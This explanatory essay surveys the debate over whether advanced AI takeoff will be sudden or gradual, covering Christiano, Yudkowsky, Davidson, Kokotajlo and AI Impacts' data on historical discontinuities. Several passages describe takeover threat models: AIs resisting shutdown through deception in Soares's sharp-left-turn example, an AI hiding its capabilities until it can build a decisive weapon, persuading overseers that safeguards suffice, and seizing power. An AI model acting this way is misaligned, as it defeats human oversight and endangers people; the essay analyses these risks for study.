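# Will advanced AI arrive suddenly or gradually, and can its risks be learned by deploying it in steps?

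## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people can do. AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from significantly useful to far beyond human ability. Researchers have argued for decades about what takeoff would look like. Some expect it to be sudden, with a single project or a short burst of progress taking the world from fairly ordinary conditions to ones that AI dominates. Others expect it to be gradual, with each system doing somewhat more than the last, so that the world has already changed a great deal by the time AGI arrives.

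Whether takeoff is sudden or gradual matters for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successively more capable AI systems, studying how people use them and how they fail, and applying the lessons to the next system. This differs from staged release, where a developer gives one system to a small or trusted group first and widens access later. If takeoff is sudden, lessons from the last harmless system may be of little use for the first dangerous one. If it is gradual, the lessons may carry over, provided that the steps are small and people have time to act on them.

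The disagreement is partly about what will happen and partly about what the words mean. Writers have used "slow", "soft", "gradual" and "continuous" for the same view, though a process can be continuous and still be fast.

### A short history

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the classic account of a sudden jump in machine intelligence. He imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

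In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which they called "foom". Yudkowsky expected it and Hanson took the gradualist side. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects their blog posts. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classified possible takeoffs by how long they would last. In the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's summary, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

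The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took over as the best-known gradualist with his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The label is relative, since he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky answered the essay in September 2021, and the two then debated it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky works, published the transcript that November.

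OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which Fortune (2025) covered in March of that year, announced that the company had stopped thinking of AGI as a single discontinuous moment and tied iterative deployment to that change of mind. The company has kept to the policy, and its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) again credits iterative deployment, after unexpected failures during internal use of a long-running model.

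### Continuity

Progress is continuous when new results are close to what a forecaster would have predicted by extending past results. A discontinuity is a result well above that prediction. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological history for clues about AI, measures the size of a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement.

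Suppose the best score on some test has risen by 4 points a year, and a new system beats the old record by 40 points. That gain would have taken ten years at the old rate, so the new system represents a ten-year discontinuity. AI Impacts finds a real but smaller discontinuity in computer chess, where a leap in 2007 was equal to a bit over five years of earlier progress.

How many years of progress a jump represents depends on how one draws the earlier trend. If a score doubles each year, from 10 to 20 to 40 to 80, and then leaps to 640 in a single advance, the leap is three doublings, or three years of progress. But on a straight line through the last two results, which rises 40 points a year, the same leap is fourteen years of progress. AI Impacts says it uses judgement in choosing how to extrapolate, which seems hard to avoid.

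The measure also fails for things that have never existed before. When the first Xootr scooter was made, the number of Xootr scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress by this measure. AI Impacts excludes such firsts because every metric that starts at zero has one. The arrival of the first AGI therefore would not by itself show whether progress was sudden or gradual. A worrying discontinuity would also appear in something people were already improving, such as the ability to turn resources into profit.

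Whether progress departs from its trend matters mostly because a large leap could put one project far ahead of everyone else and make a single deployment more important than all the others. AI Impacts thinks both outcomes arguably require a large discontinuity. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), an essay defending the continuous view, questions whether a decisive lead requires one. Rifles improved a little each decade, yet the countries rich enough to manufacture them gained a large advantage over those that could not. So continuity makes it less likely that one actor leaps ahead of its closest rivals, but it is less reassuring for anyone already far behind.

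### Speed

Speed refers to calendar time, and progress can be very fast without any break in the trend. The essay on misconceptions gives the example of generative adversarial networks, an earlier technique for producing images. In 2014 they made poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. The improvements came quickly, but no single paper was far ahead of the one before it.

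Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski safely. Tom Davidson, the researcher in the title, built a detailed model of takeoff. He expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman AI within a further year. People used to call this sort of forecast "slow takeoff", but it is moderate on Bostrom's timescale. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats speed and continuity as separate properties and warns that the "slow" scenario is by no means slow.

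Even Good's intelligence explosion could happen without a discontinuity. AI Impacts notes that if each generation of AI speeds up the next, each step might be only a little faster than the last. People living through it might still be unable to tell it from a jump.

MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view rather than the institute's, criticizes OpenAI's 2025 post for using "continuous" as though it meant slow and manageable. OpenAI's post forecasts that the world after AGI will differ from today's more than today's does from the 1500s, with the transformation starting within a few years. The MIRI author thinks that forecast is reasonable, but objects that being able to predict an upheaval does not make it safe. This seems right as far as it goes, since continuity helps a developer anticipate the next system but does not guarantee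 enough time to fix what went wrong with the current one.

### Capability and impact

Davidson's three-year figure is about what AI can do. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* treats how soon this affects the world as a separate question.

In his terms, capability takeoff runs from significantly capable AI to billions of AGIs, and impact takeoff runs from AI that significantly affects the world to AI that transforms it. He counts AI's economic effect as significant when it adds about $5 trillion a year to world output. "Transformative" means a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of economic growth.

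Capability is hard to measure because most benchmarks cover narrow tasks. Davidson's main measure is the number of years between when AI could "readily" automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and when it could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. AI can readily automate a task if the necessary workflow changes would be profitable, organisations that prioritised them could finish within a year, and there is enough computing power to run as many copies as are needed to replace the workers. Davidson admits that nobody can measure most of this directly today, and his figures come from his model.

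AI's capability and its impact can grow at different speeds. A fast capability takeoff produces a slow impact takeoff if regulation, safety concerns or other obstacles keep capable AI out of most of the economy and give way only over decades. The reverse happens if the delay before adoption shrinks as systems improve. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation blocks nearly all of AI's economic effects until a misaligned AGI, one that acts against its developers' intentions, takes power by force. Almost everyone would experience this as sudden, even if capability had risen smoothly for years.

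### Christiano's economic test

Christiano proposed defining "slow takeoff" by the growth of world output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the start of the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be extraordinary by modern standards.

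To see how the test works, suppose human workers produce a constant 100 units a year, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Between years 4 and 5, AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output, and total output doubles within a single year for the first time. Over the previous four years, the total rose from 101.2 to 200, just short of doubling. Ordinary growth in human output would make that a full doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as slow.

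If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output climbs from 12.5 to 125 units and the total from 112.5 to 225. Four years before that doubling began, AI output was about a thousandth of a unit and the total was 100. The total grew by only one eighth in those four years, so this takeoff counts as fast. Yet AI output followed an unbroken exponential, and a forecaster with good data on it could have predicted every year. Christiano's test measures the speed of economic impact, so even a perfectly continuous takeoff can count as fast.

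The assumption that human and AI output simply add up also matters. If AI also makes human workers more productive, total output starts to climb earlier, and the takeoff is more likely to count as slow. How much people and AI will complement each other is disputed.

Kokotajlo checked whether the economy has ever failed Christiano's test by searching historical estimates of world output for any doubling in *n* years that came without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. He found two apparent exceptions, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The industrial revolution was not an exception. Davidson instead divides each doubling time by the next, and counts a ratio of 4 or more as fast takeoff and 2 or less as slow. The ratios were between 2 and 3 for the doublings between 1100 and 1913, and have all been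 below 2 since then. For the transition to advanced AI, he guesses there will be a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, with a better than 20% chance of one above 8.

It is hard to know how far to rely on this history, because the records for the ancient cases are sparse and there have been very few transitions of the relevant size. The modern record offers little reassurance to anyone who thinks advanced AI resembles the start of farming more than the steam engine.

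### Kokotajlo's objection to GDP

Kokotajlo's more basic objection is that world output is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that the important date for AI risk is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. This could happen before AI visibly affects GDP.

His reasons are mostly about what each outcome requires. To speed up the whole world economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, and firms have to design new products, build factories and get past established competitors and regulators, all of which takes years. A political or military takeover might need only one very capable system, even one that costs a million dollars a day to run. Rival governments might also hoard their best AI, so that little of it reaches the market. And an AI with bad aims might only need to persuade the people in charge that existing safeguards work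 and that those who ask for more are too anxious, rather than defeat the world's armies at the outset.

Kokotajlo cites the European empires as a precedent. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, while world output was still close to its trend since antiquity. The example can be challenged because growth in some of the conquering countries had arguably already picked up by then, so national figures might have given a warning that the world total did not. Kokotajlo accepts that figures for the most advanced countries are a better gauge, and that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. But he claims only that the two are loosely connected, and the challenge to his example doesn't refute that.

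Davidson largely agrees. He keeps GDP among his measures because it tracks military power and technological progress, but he treats it as a lagging indicator that may not change until long after dangerous capabilities exist. GDP can also stall while capability rises rapidly. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold if machines, buildings and technology stay fixed. He therefore focuses mainly on capability. The world economy could still be growing at 3% a year whether a takeoff has barely begun or is nearly over.

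## The case for a sudden jump

The people most associated with the idea of a sudden takeoff are Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They make several arguments, and one can fail even if the others hold. The most famous is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, but much of the case doesn't depend on it. The other arguments draw on human evolution, how inventions work, and how little of AI's progress might be visible before a catastrophe.

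### Human evolution

Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that humans have no extra engineering module that would explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees didn't. They say the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger. Brains in the human lineage grew gradually, yet humans gained far more power over the world than chimpanzees, and did so quickly by evolutionary standards.

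Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) drew opposite lessons from this. Yudkowsky inferred that a small change to a chimp-like design can open up a great many fields at once, and that AI developers might come across a similar one. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and it favoured hominids who could chip handaxes and outwit one another. Yet the resulting brains could also handle nuclear physics and metallurgy, which no ancestor had practised. In his terms, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human "brain tech" but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment.

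Astral Codex Ten points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only humans took over the planet. The change from a chimp-like ancestor to modern people took seven million years, a small part of the 500 million years in which animals have been evolving brains. If the history of AI since the mid-1950s ran on the same scale, AI would go from chimp level to human level in about a year, though the blog calls this comparison forced.

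If evolution is a good guide, developers should at some point build a system that is only slightly larger or better designed than a nearly useless one but vastly more powerful. Believers in continuity deny this. Christiano argues that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, making technology or accumulating culture, so there may have been simple changes that would have made them far better at all of these but never occurred. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. AI companies are unlikely to miss such an easy improvement, because they are trying to sell useful systems.

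AI Impacts goes a little further, arguing that evolution selected for short-term physical and social success, and that it's unclear whether humans were disproportionately better at this than earlier hominids. If they weren't, someone deliberately breeding for human-like achievement could probably have produced an animal with a chimp-sized brain that was human-like but somewhat less capable.

It is also unclear how much of human success comes from individual brains, as opposed to language and the sharing of innovations. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, notes that the great leap did not come soon after human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, which fits a slow build-up of shared knowledge at least as well as a change in the brain. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, reports the AI researcher Quintin Pope's argument that humans pass on ideas at a far higher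 rate than other animals do, and that language models already share this advantage, so AI can't gain it a second time. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree, accepting that language and science may not act as thresholds for AI, which had some knowledge of both from the start.

Yudkowsky replies that Christiano has shown only that AI might go differently from evolution, and has then gone back to assuming smoothness without arguing for it. That is a fair complaint about the burden of proof, but Yudkowsky also grants that the curve should look different when people are aiming at generality. The analogy still shows that small changes can have enormous returns, but it gives little evidence of how likely developers are to find those returns all at once. Astral Codex Ten also concluded that the comparison deserves little weight.

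### A missing ingredient

Yudkowsky often compares AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom can release more neutrons. The multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. Suppose a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons. After 10,000 rounds, a factor of 0.999 leaves fewer than one neutron on average, while a factor of 1.001 leaves about 22 million. The factor rises smoothly as someone adds a little more uranium, and nothing special happens to the uranium when the factor passes 1.

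General intelligence might have a threshold, with systems just below it being of little use and systems just above it transforming the world. Yudkowsky gives the example of the Wright brothers, whose prototypes before their first successful aeroplane were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a related possibility, in which programmers lack one key insight while everything else matures. Once somebody had that insight, AI would go from below human level to far above it.

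Nobody knows what the missing ingredient would be. Yudkowsky and Soares, in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest long-term memory and continuous learning. They also consider a mixture of abilities that must each be good enough before the whole works. They think reaching the next threshold might take a model three or four times larger, or a new architecture and ten years of science.

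Byrnes's more specific candidate is the ability to generate ideas, select the good ones and keep building on them, as people must to make scientific progress. He thought the public models of early 2025 could do some of this but could not make the results last. They could build on a correction only within a single context window, the limited text a model can take into account at once, whereas a mathematician who sees that an idea is wrong drops it for good. An AI that could do all three things in any field could go arbitrarily far beyond what people know.

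Christiano doubts that there is any such "secret sauce". He argues that if universality (the capacity to keep learning until one can do anything) is so valuable, designers will accept higher costs and lower speed to get it early, so the first universal systems will be weak. Yudkowsky finds this plausible but doesn't think it would delay a jump much, since somebody could then give the weak system a hundred times more computing power. In his view, the economy could double over four years first only if an AI were general enough to cause the doubling but not general enough to build something much better, and if nobody else found the better design during those years. He sees no reason to expect both conditions to hold.

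AI Impacts reviewed eleven arguments for a discontinuity around AGI, several of them variants of this one, and finds none convincing. Its replies rely heavily on the rarity of large jumps. It had verified only about five cases in which one advance matched more than ten years of earlier progress. One argument is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things, and few of them caused a jump. Another argument is that AI is cheap to copy once it exists. AI Impacts replies that audio players are also cheap to copy, and each copy of a new one replaces a player that was only slightly worse.

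Its most interesting reply is that performance can jump when a technology becomes much more valuable past some threshold. Suppose that the best guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times more useful if it could reach 500. Manufacturers would then be willing to spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach 500, because buyers would pay for it. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may fit this pattern, since they were a huge leap in explosive power for their weight but not obviously in cost-effectiveness.

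Pricing I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine this way makes less sense, though. A gun manufacturer knows in advance that 500 metres per second is worth paying for. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody knows where the thresholds of intelligence lie, AI developers can't plan their spending to reach one gradually, and they may cross it cheaply and by accident. As the nuclear example suggests, cost-effectiveness is also the wrong measure for some purposes, because the harm a bomb does depends on its power. AI Impacts calls the question open, and its survey predates large language models. The survey therefore shows that the case for a threshold is unproven, but it gives less reason to think that no threshold exists.

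A narrower version of the threshold argument has held up less well. According to this version, all human brains are nearly identical in design, so the range of human-level intelligence must be very narrow, and AI will cross it almost before anyone notices. AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* describes this argument and rejects it. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein. Clara Collier replies in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that AI has spent plenty of time there. Christiano had predicted in 2021 that AI would progress slowly through the human range on many tasks. A threshold could still exist higher up, but the similarity of human brains is no longer much of a reason to expect one.

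### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), predicts a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's capabilities extend to new fields much further than its alignment with its developers' intentions does. He expects some team to train an AI that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own, probably without specific training for its most impressive feats. He also expects that, at the same moment, the good behaviour the team trained into it will prove shallow.

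Soares illustrates this with an imaginary company called OpenMind. Its staff train AIs to let certain characters in video games remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works, and the staff conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AIs become general enough to see that being shut down would interfere with whatever they are trying to do, and they start to resist, using deception where that helps.

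Soares thinks capabilities carry over, even when alignment doesn't, because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. A false belief leads to failed predictions in any field, so training keeps pushing systems towards the same general competence. Nothing comparable pushes their goals towards what people want, because an AI can reason well in pursuit of almost any goal.

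He again uses evolution as an analogy. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes by giving them hunger and sexual desire, but not a conscious aim to spread their genes. The difference hardly mattered until people could reason well enough to invent contraception.

Soares claims here both that competence arrives in many fields at once and that alignment generalises badly. Believers in continuity need to deny only the first claim. They could accept the second and expect alignment to fail gradually, with each new system showing a few more problems than the last.

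Other critics dispute the claim about alignment. According to Byrnes's summary, Pope and Beren Millidge, another AI researcher, argue that alignment should generalise further than capabilities because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. Most people, for example, firmly oppose making a super-plague but have no idea how to make one. An AI that had learned people's preferences could apply them to actions that no person knows how to carry out. Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace question the analogy with evolution. Evolution's "alignment" of humans may not have failed so badly, since humans have not died out, most still want children, and their descendants may yet spread through the universe.

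Byrnes thinks that both sides are partly right, and that much depends on supervision. He imagines a designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa, leaves, and comes back today. She would find people choosing options they had invented and she had never tested for, such as taking drugs to suppress the appetites she gave them and exploring video games instead of the landscape. Human developers would not leave their AI alone for 100,000 years, but if it keeps inventing new options, they may be unable to keep up. Although Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, he would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years, which would be very fast but less sudden than the jump Soares describes.

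The sharp left turn is also hard to test in advance. Soares expects AI to improve on measures of alignment beforehand, and regards this as false reassurance. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI cross important capability thresholds without the turn, though he can't specify those thresholds. He admits that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it's too late, and says he doesn't find this convenient. The behaviour of current systems, good or bad, therefore can't settle the disagreement between him and his critics.

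### Ordinary growth, then catastrophe

In 2021 Yudkowsky mainly expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone. He therefore expected neither the leap to an enormous growth rate usually associated with a fast takeoff nor the four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicts.

Yudkowsky thinks regulation and slow adoption will keep earlier AI from having much economic effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little, because most of the delay comes from approval and manufacture. Flawless machine translation wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration, and laws against building houses would also apply to AIs. But an AI that can take over doesn't need customers or permits. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky has seriously suggested that AI might destroy the world before the average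 person can buy a self-driving car.

Deception could also hide progress. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that can conceal 95% of what it does from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that can conceal everything is free to act. Behaviour can therefore change abruptly even if the ability to conceal improves smoothly. In Astral Codex Ten's example, an AI has an IQ of 200, which doubles every six months, and believes it needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best plan is to spend a year appearing less capable than it is. The argument only works if the AI already has hostile aims and can judge its own position well.

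Christiano accepts that present AI is slow to spread. He expects very powerful AI to spread quickly, and the systems in between to spread at an intermediate speed. He also expects signs outside consumer markets. He told Yudkowsky that before anything extreme happens, a company like Google should be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, while chip production expands massively and investors bid up AI companies. Yudkowsky agreed that such spending might add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output. But he noted that the prices of Tesla shares and Bitcoin had also soared without much effect on housing or steel.

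Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree less here than their exchange suggests. Christiano says a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day change their minds. Both therefore think that obstacles to using AI can lead to a sudden jump later. They disagree about whether those obstacles would persist in AI research and investment, where companies have the most to gain and need few permits. Christiano is more persuasive on this point, because regulators who can keep an AI from building houses have much less say over what a laboratory does with its own computers. But if AI advances mainly in research and investment first, the warning will be visible mainly to people who follow the AI industry, and Yudkowsky doubts that governments would act on it anyway. He cites the pandemic, when rich countries that had secured their own vaccines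 did not rush to build more factories.

### Smooth only in hindsight

Christiano is confident that AI will progress continuously, largely because most past technologies improved along fairly steady curves. Yudkowsky objects that people usually find the steady curve afterwards, once they know what to measure.

Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though nobody can measure it directly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports progress on some benchmark. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, it transforms society. Researchers later work out the right measure and find that the AI improved at its usual rate in both years.

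Yudkowsky argues that technology, cognitive ability and impact on the world each follow their own curve, and that one can be smooth without the next being smooth. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added only a little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. Similarly, no earlier cryptocurrency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate from the measures available at the time will keep being surprised by the results that matter, even if historians can later draw a smooth graph.

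Christiano replies by naming the measures in advance. They include how much computing power a given task requires as techniques improve, and how good the results are for a fixed amount of spending. For Go, he would plot playing strength against money spent on research. He guesses that AlphaGo would look unremarkable on that plot, since DeepMind put a large team on a problem that had previously attracted little investment. A surge like that is much harder to repeat once an industry has invested trillions. He admitted that he didn't know the history of computer Go in much detail. AI Impacts had not investigated a similar claim about AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, and thought that one such case would not raise the odds of a sudden jump to AGI by much.

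The objection weakens the evidence for continuity without supporting a jump. It also applies to Yudkowsky's own examples, since he picked Bitcoin and AlphaGo knowing how they turned out. And it is somewhat weaker now than in 2021, because people have since drawn at least one curve beforehand. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks they can complete. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that this length has grown roughly exponentially for several years, but they dispute whether a smooth rise in task length means a smooth rise in what AI can do to the world.

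### If AI keeps improving by scaling

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power. If it continues to drive progress, that weakens the missing-ingredient argument most, at least the version that depends on a sudden insight. Yudkowsky himself allowed in 2021 that systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might follow a smoother path than evolution did, but he expected something deeper to come along before they transformed the economy.

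There could still be a threshold that depends on size alone, and the argument from evolution could still hold, since it is partly about bigger brains. But AI models have already grown a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares note that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is about five quadruplings, and none had an effect comparable to the one that supposedly separated humans from chimpanzees. Parameters are only loosely like neurons, and the next quadrupling could be different, but the analogy gives no particular reason to expect that.

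Scaling weakens the other arguments much less. Regulation and deception could hide progress whatever its source. A developer might predict a larger model's test scores without knowing which of its new abilities will matter, so part of the hindsight objection remains. The sharp left turn argument no longer supports a sudden change unless increasing a model's size can produce a threshold, but alignment might fail to carry over to new situations even if progress is gradual.

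Yudkowsky and Soares say their case for catastrophe does not depend on a fast takeoff, which they think mainly makes it more urgent to act. Collier disagrees, pointing to the scenario in their book where engineers leave an AI called Sable thinking overnight and it finds a workable escape plan for the first time. Replying for MIRI in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025) argues that gradual progress would usefully let people practice on weaker systems, but would not let them retry once an AI was strong enough to take over.

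Collier then narrowed her claim. She agreed that Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not need an intelligence explosion, but maintained that it needs a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems to show that present methods are certain to fail. She would grant that the chance of disaster is unacceptably high even without such a break.

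## The case for a continuous ramp

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff starts from the observation that before anyone builds a technology that works extremely well, someone has usually built one that works slightly worse. He agrees with Yudkowsky that superintelligent AI would transform the world. He thinks they disagree mostly about what happens before it exists, and he expects weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then.

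### A slightly worse version comes first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that it is easier to work out how to build a slightly worse version of AGI than AGI itself, so somebody will do that first. The slightly worse version would make the economy grow almost as fast and give its owners almost as much military power. Earlier systems will therefore already be changing the world very quickly by the time AGI arrives.

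The prospect of profit makes an earlier, weaker version likely. Suppose a company could raise $100 billion to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because the investors would have made enormous profits in the meantime. For AGI to arrive suddenly, every developer and investor would have to miss this opportunity. That becomes less likely as more well-funded groups search for any improvement they can sell.

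Christiano also claims that a slow takeoff means faster progress, because for a given arrival date of superintelligence, more change happens before it. Yudkowsky called this disingenuous, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually also expect superintelligence later, so they don't predict more change in the next few years. Both points are correct. Christiano expected even a "slow" takeoff to take only a few years, and warned that people could easily mishandle it if they didn't prepare in advance.

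Yudkowsky's main objection, which he illustrated with Bitcoin, is that having 95% of the ideas behind a success may bring far less than 95% of its effect. He also thinks a slightly worse version could exist without mattering much, because a company's board may commit serious money only after seeing the more exciting result.

Christiano can reply that he means systems that are slightly less useful, regardless of how similar their designs are. But he has to show that such systems usually exist. An aeroplane missing a wing has most of an aeroplane's parts but is of very little use. Incomplete designs lose more of their usefulness in some technologies than in others, so the argument depends partly on how technologies have developed in the past.

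### How often technologies have jumped

The most thorough evidence comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Its researchers collected possible cases of sudden progress from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose ways to measure each one, such as the weight of cotton one person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

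AI Impacts measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the time since the previous data point. An invention that brought 100 years' worth of progress five years after the previous data point was therefore 95 years early. AI Impacts counted jumps of at least ten years and classed those of at least 100 years as large. It called a jump "robust" if the new result was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. This test depends on judgement and excludes many jumps in noisy or patchy records.

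Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, and seven of those events are in the table.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
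| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBCO, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

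Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists features that might explain this jump. The weapons used a newly discovered source of energy and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 money. By the time scientists understood that such weapons were possible, it was already worth pursuing them on a huge scale. AI could share some of these features, especially a threshold like critical mass.

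The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly only a few hundred feet. Its speed was about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes became faster for another sixteen years before one could cross the ocean without stopping, and that one flew about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

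Grace thinks people could have predicted the jump from intercontinental missiles for a similar reason. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone who saw rockets improving faster than aeroplanes could have predicted that delivery speeds would leap once rockets had the range. This partly supports Christiano, since the underlying progress was gradual, but anyone watching only the record for crossing the Atlantic could still have been surprised.

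### What base rate follows

The average trend had a large, robust jump about once every thousand years, which is about a 0.1% chance in any given year and 3% over thirty years. But these jumps were large enough to account for about 14% of all the progress in the average trend.

The 14% figure is probably the better guide to AGI. If AI eventually crosses some important level of ability, the chance that it does so during a large jump depends on how many levels such jumps cover, which is more than their rarity suggests. But 14% is a loose upper estimate, because AI Impacts deliberately chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. Its earlier review relied on only about five verified jumps. The later study found fifteen events that clearly caused a jump of ten years or more, and another 48 that might have. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still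 not that common.

The results also depend on how one extends the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and on a curve that allows for this, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

Another difficulty is that the study measures jumps in years, and AI improves a lot in a year. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023. A single jump from one to the other would have been about four years ahead of trend, and AI Impacts counts only jumps of ten years or more. It found none in its two AI trends, computer chess and image recognition. That is some evidence for continuity, but a much smaller jump could still dangerously surprise a developer.

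Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in rate, and in fourteen of those, a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden advance in AI would be a reason to expect more fast progress rather than a return to the old trend.

### The record of economic growth

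World output is a broader measure than any of these, and it has mostly grown in the way Christiano expects. *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (AI Impacts, 2020), Kokotajlo's search for exceptions, found only two, both around the start of farming. In the earlier and less certain one, output doubled in 6,000 years, though it would have taken about 45,000 years at the rate recorded just before.

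Christiano originally said his four-year threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. He accepted that this was wrong when someone pointed out these results. He is still somewhat sceptical of the ancient figures and suspects that future revisions will make the accelerations look less sharp, but he now compares a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution sped up about 10,000 times.

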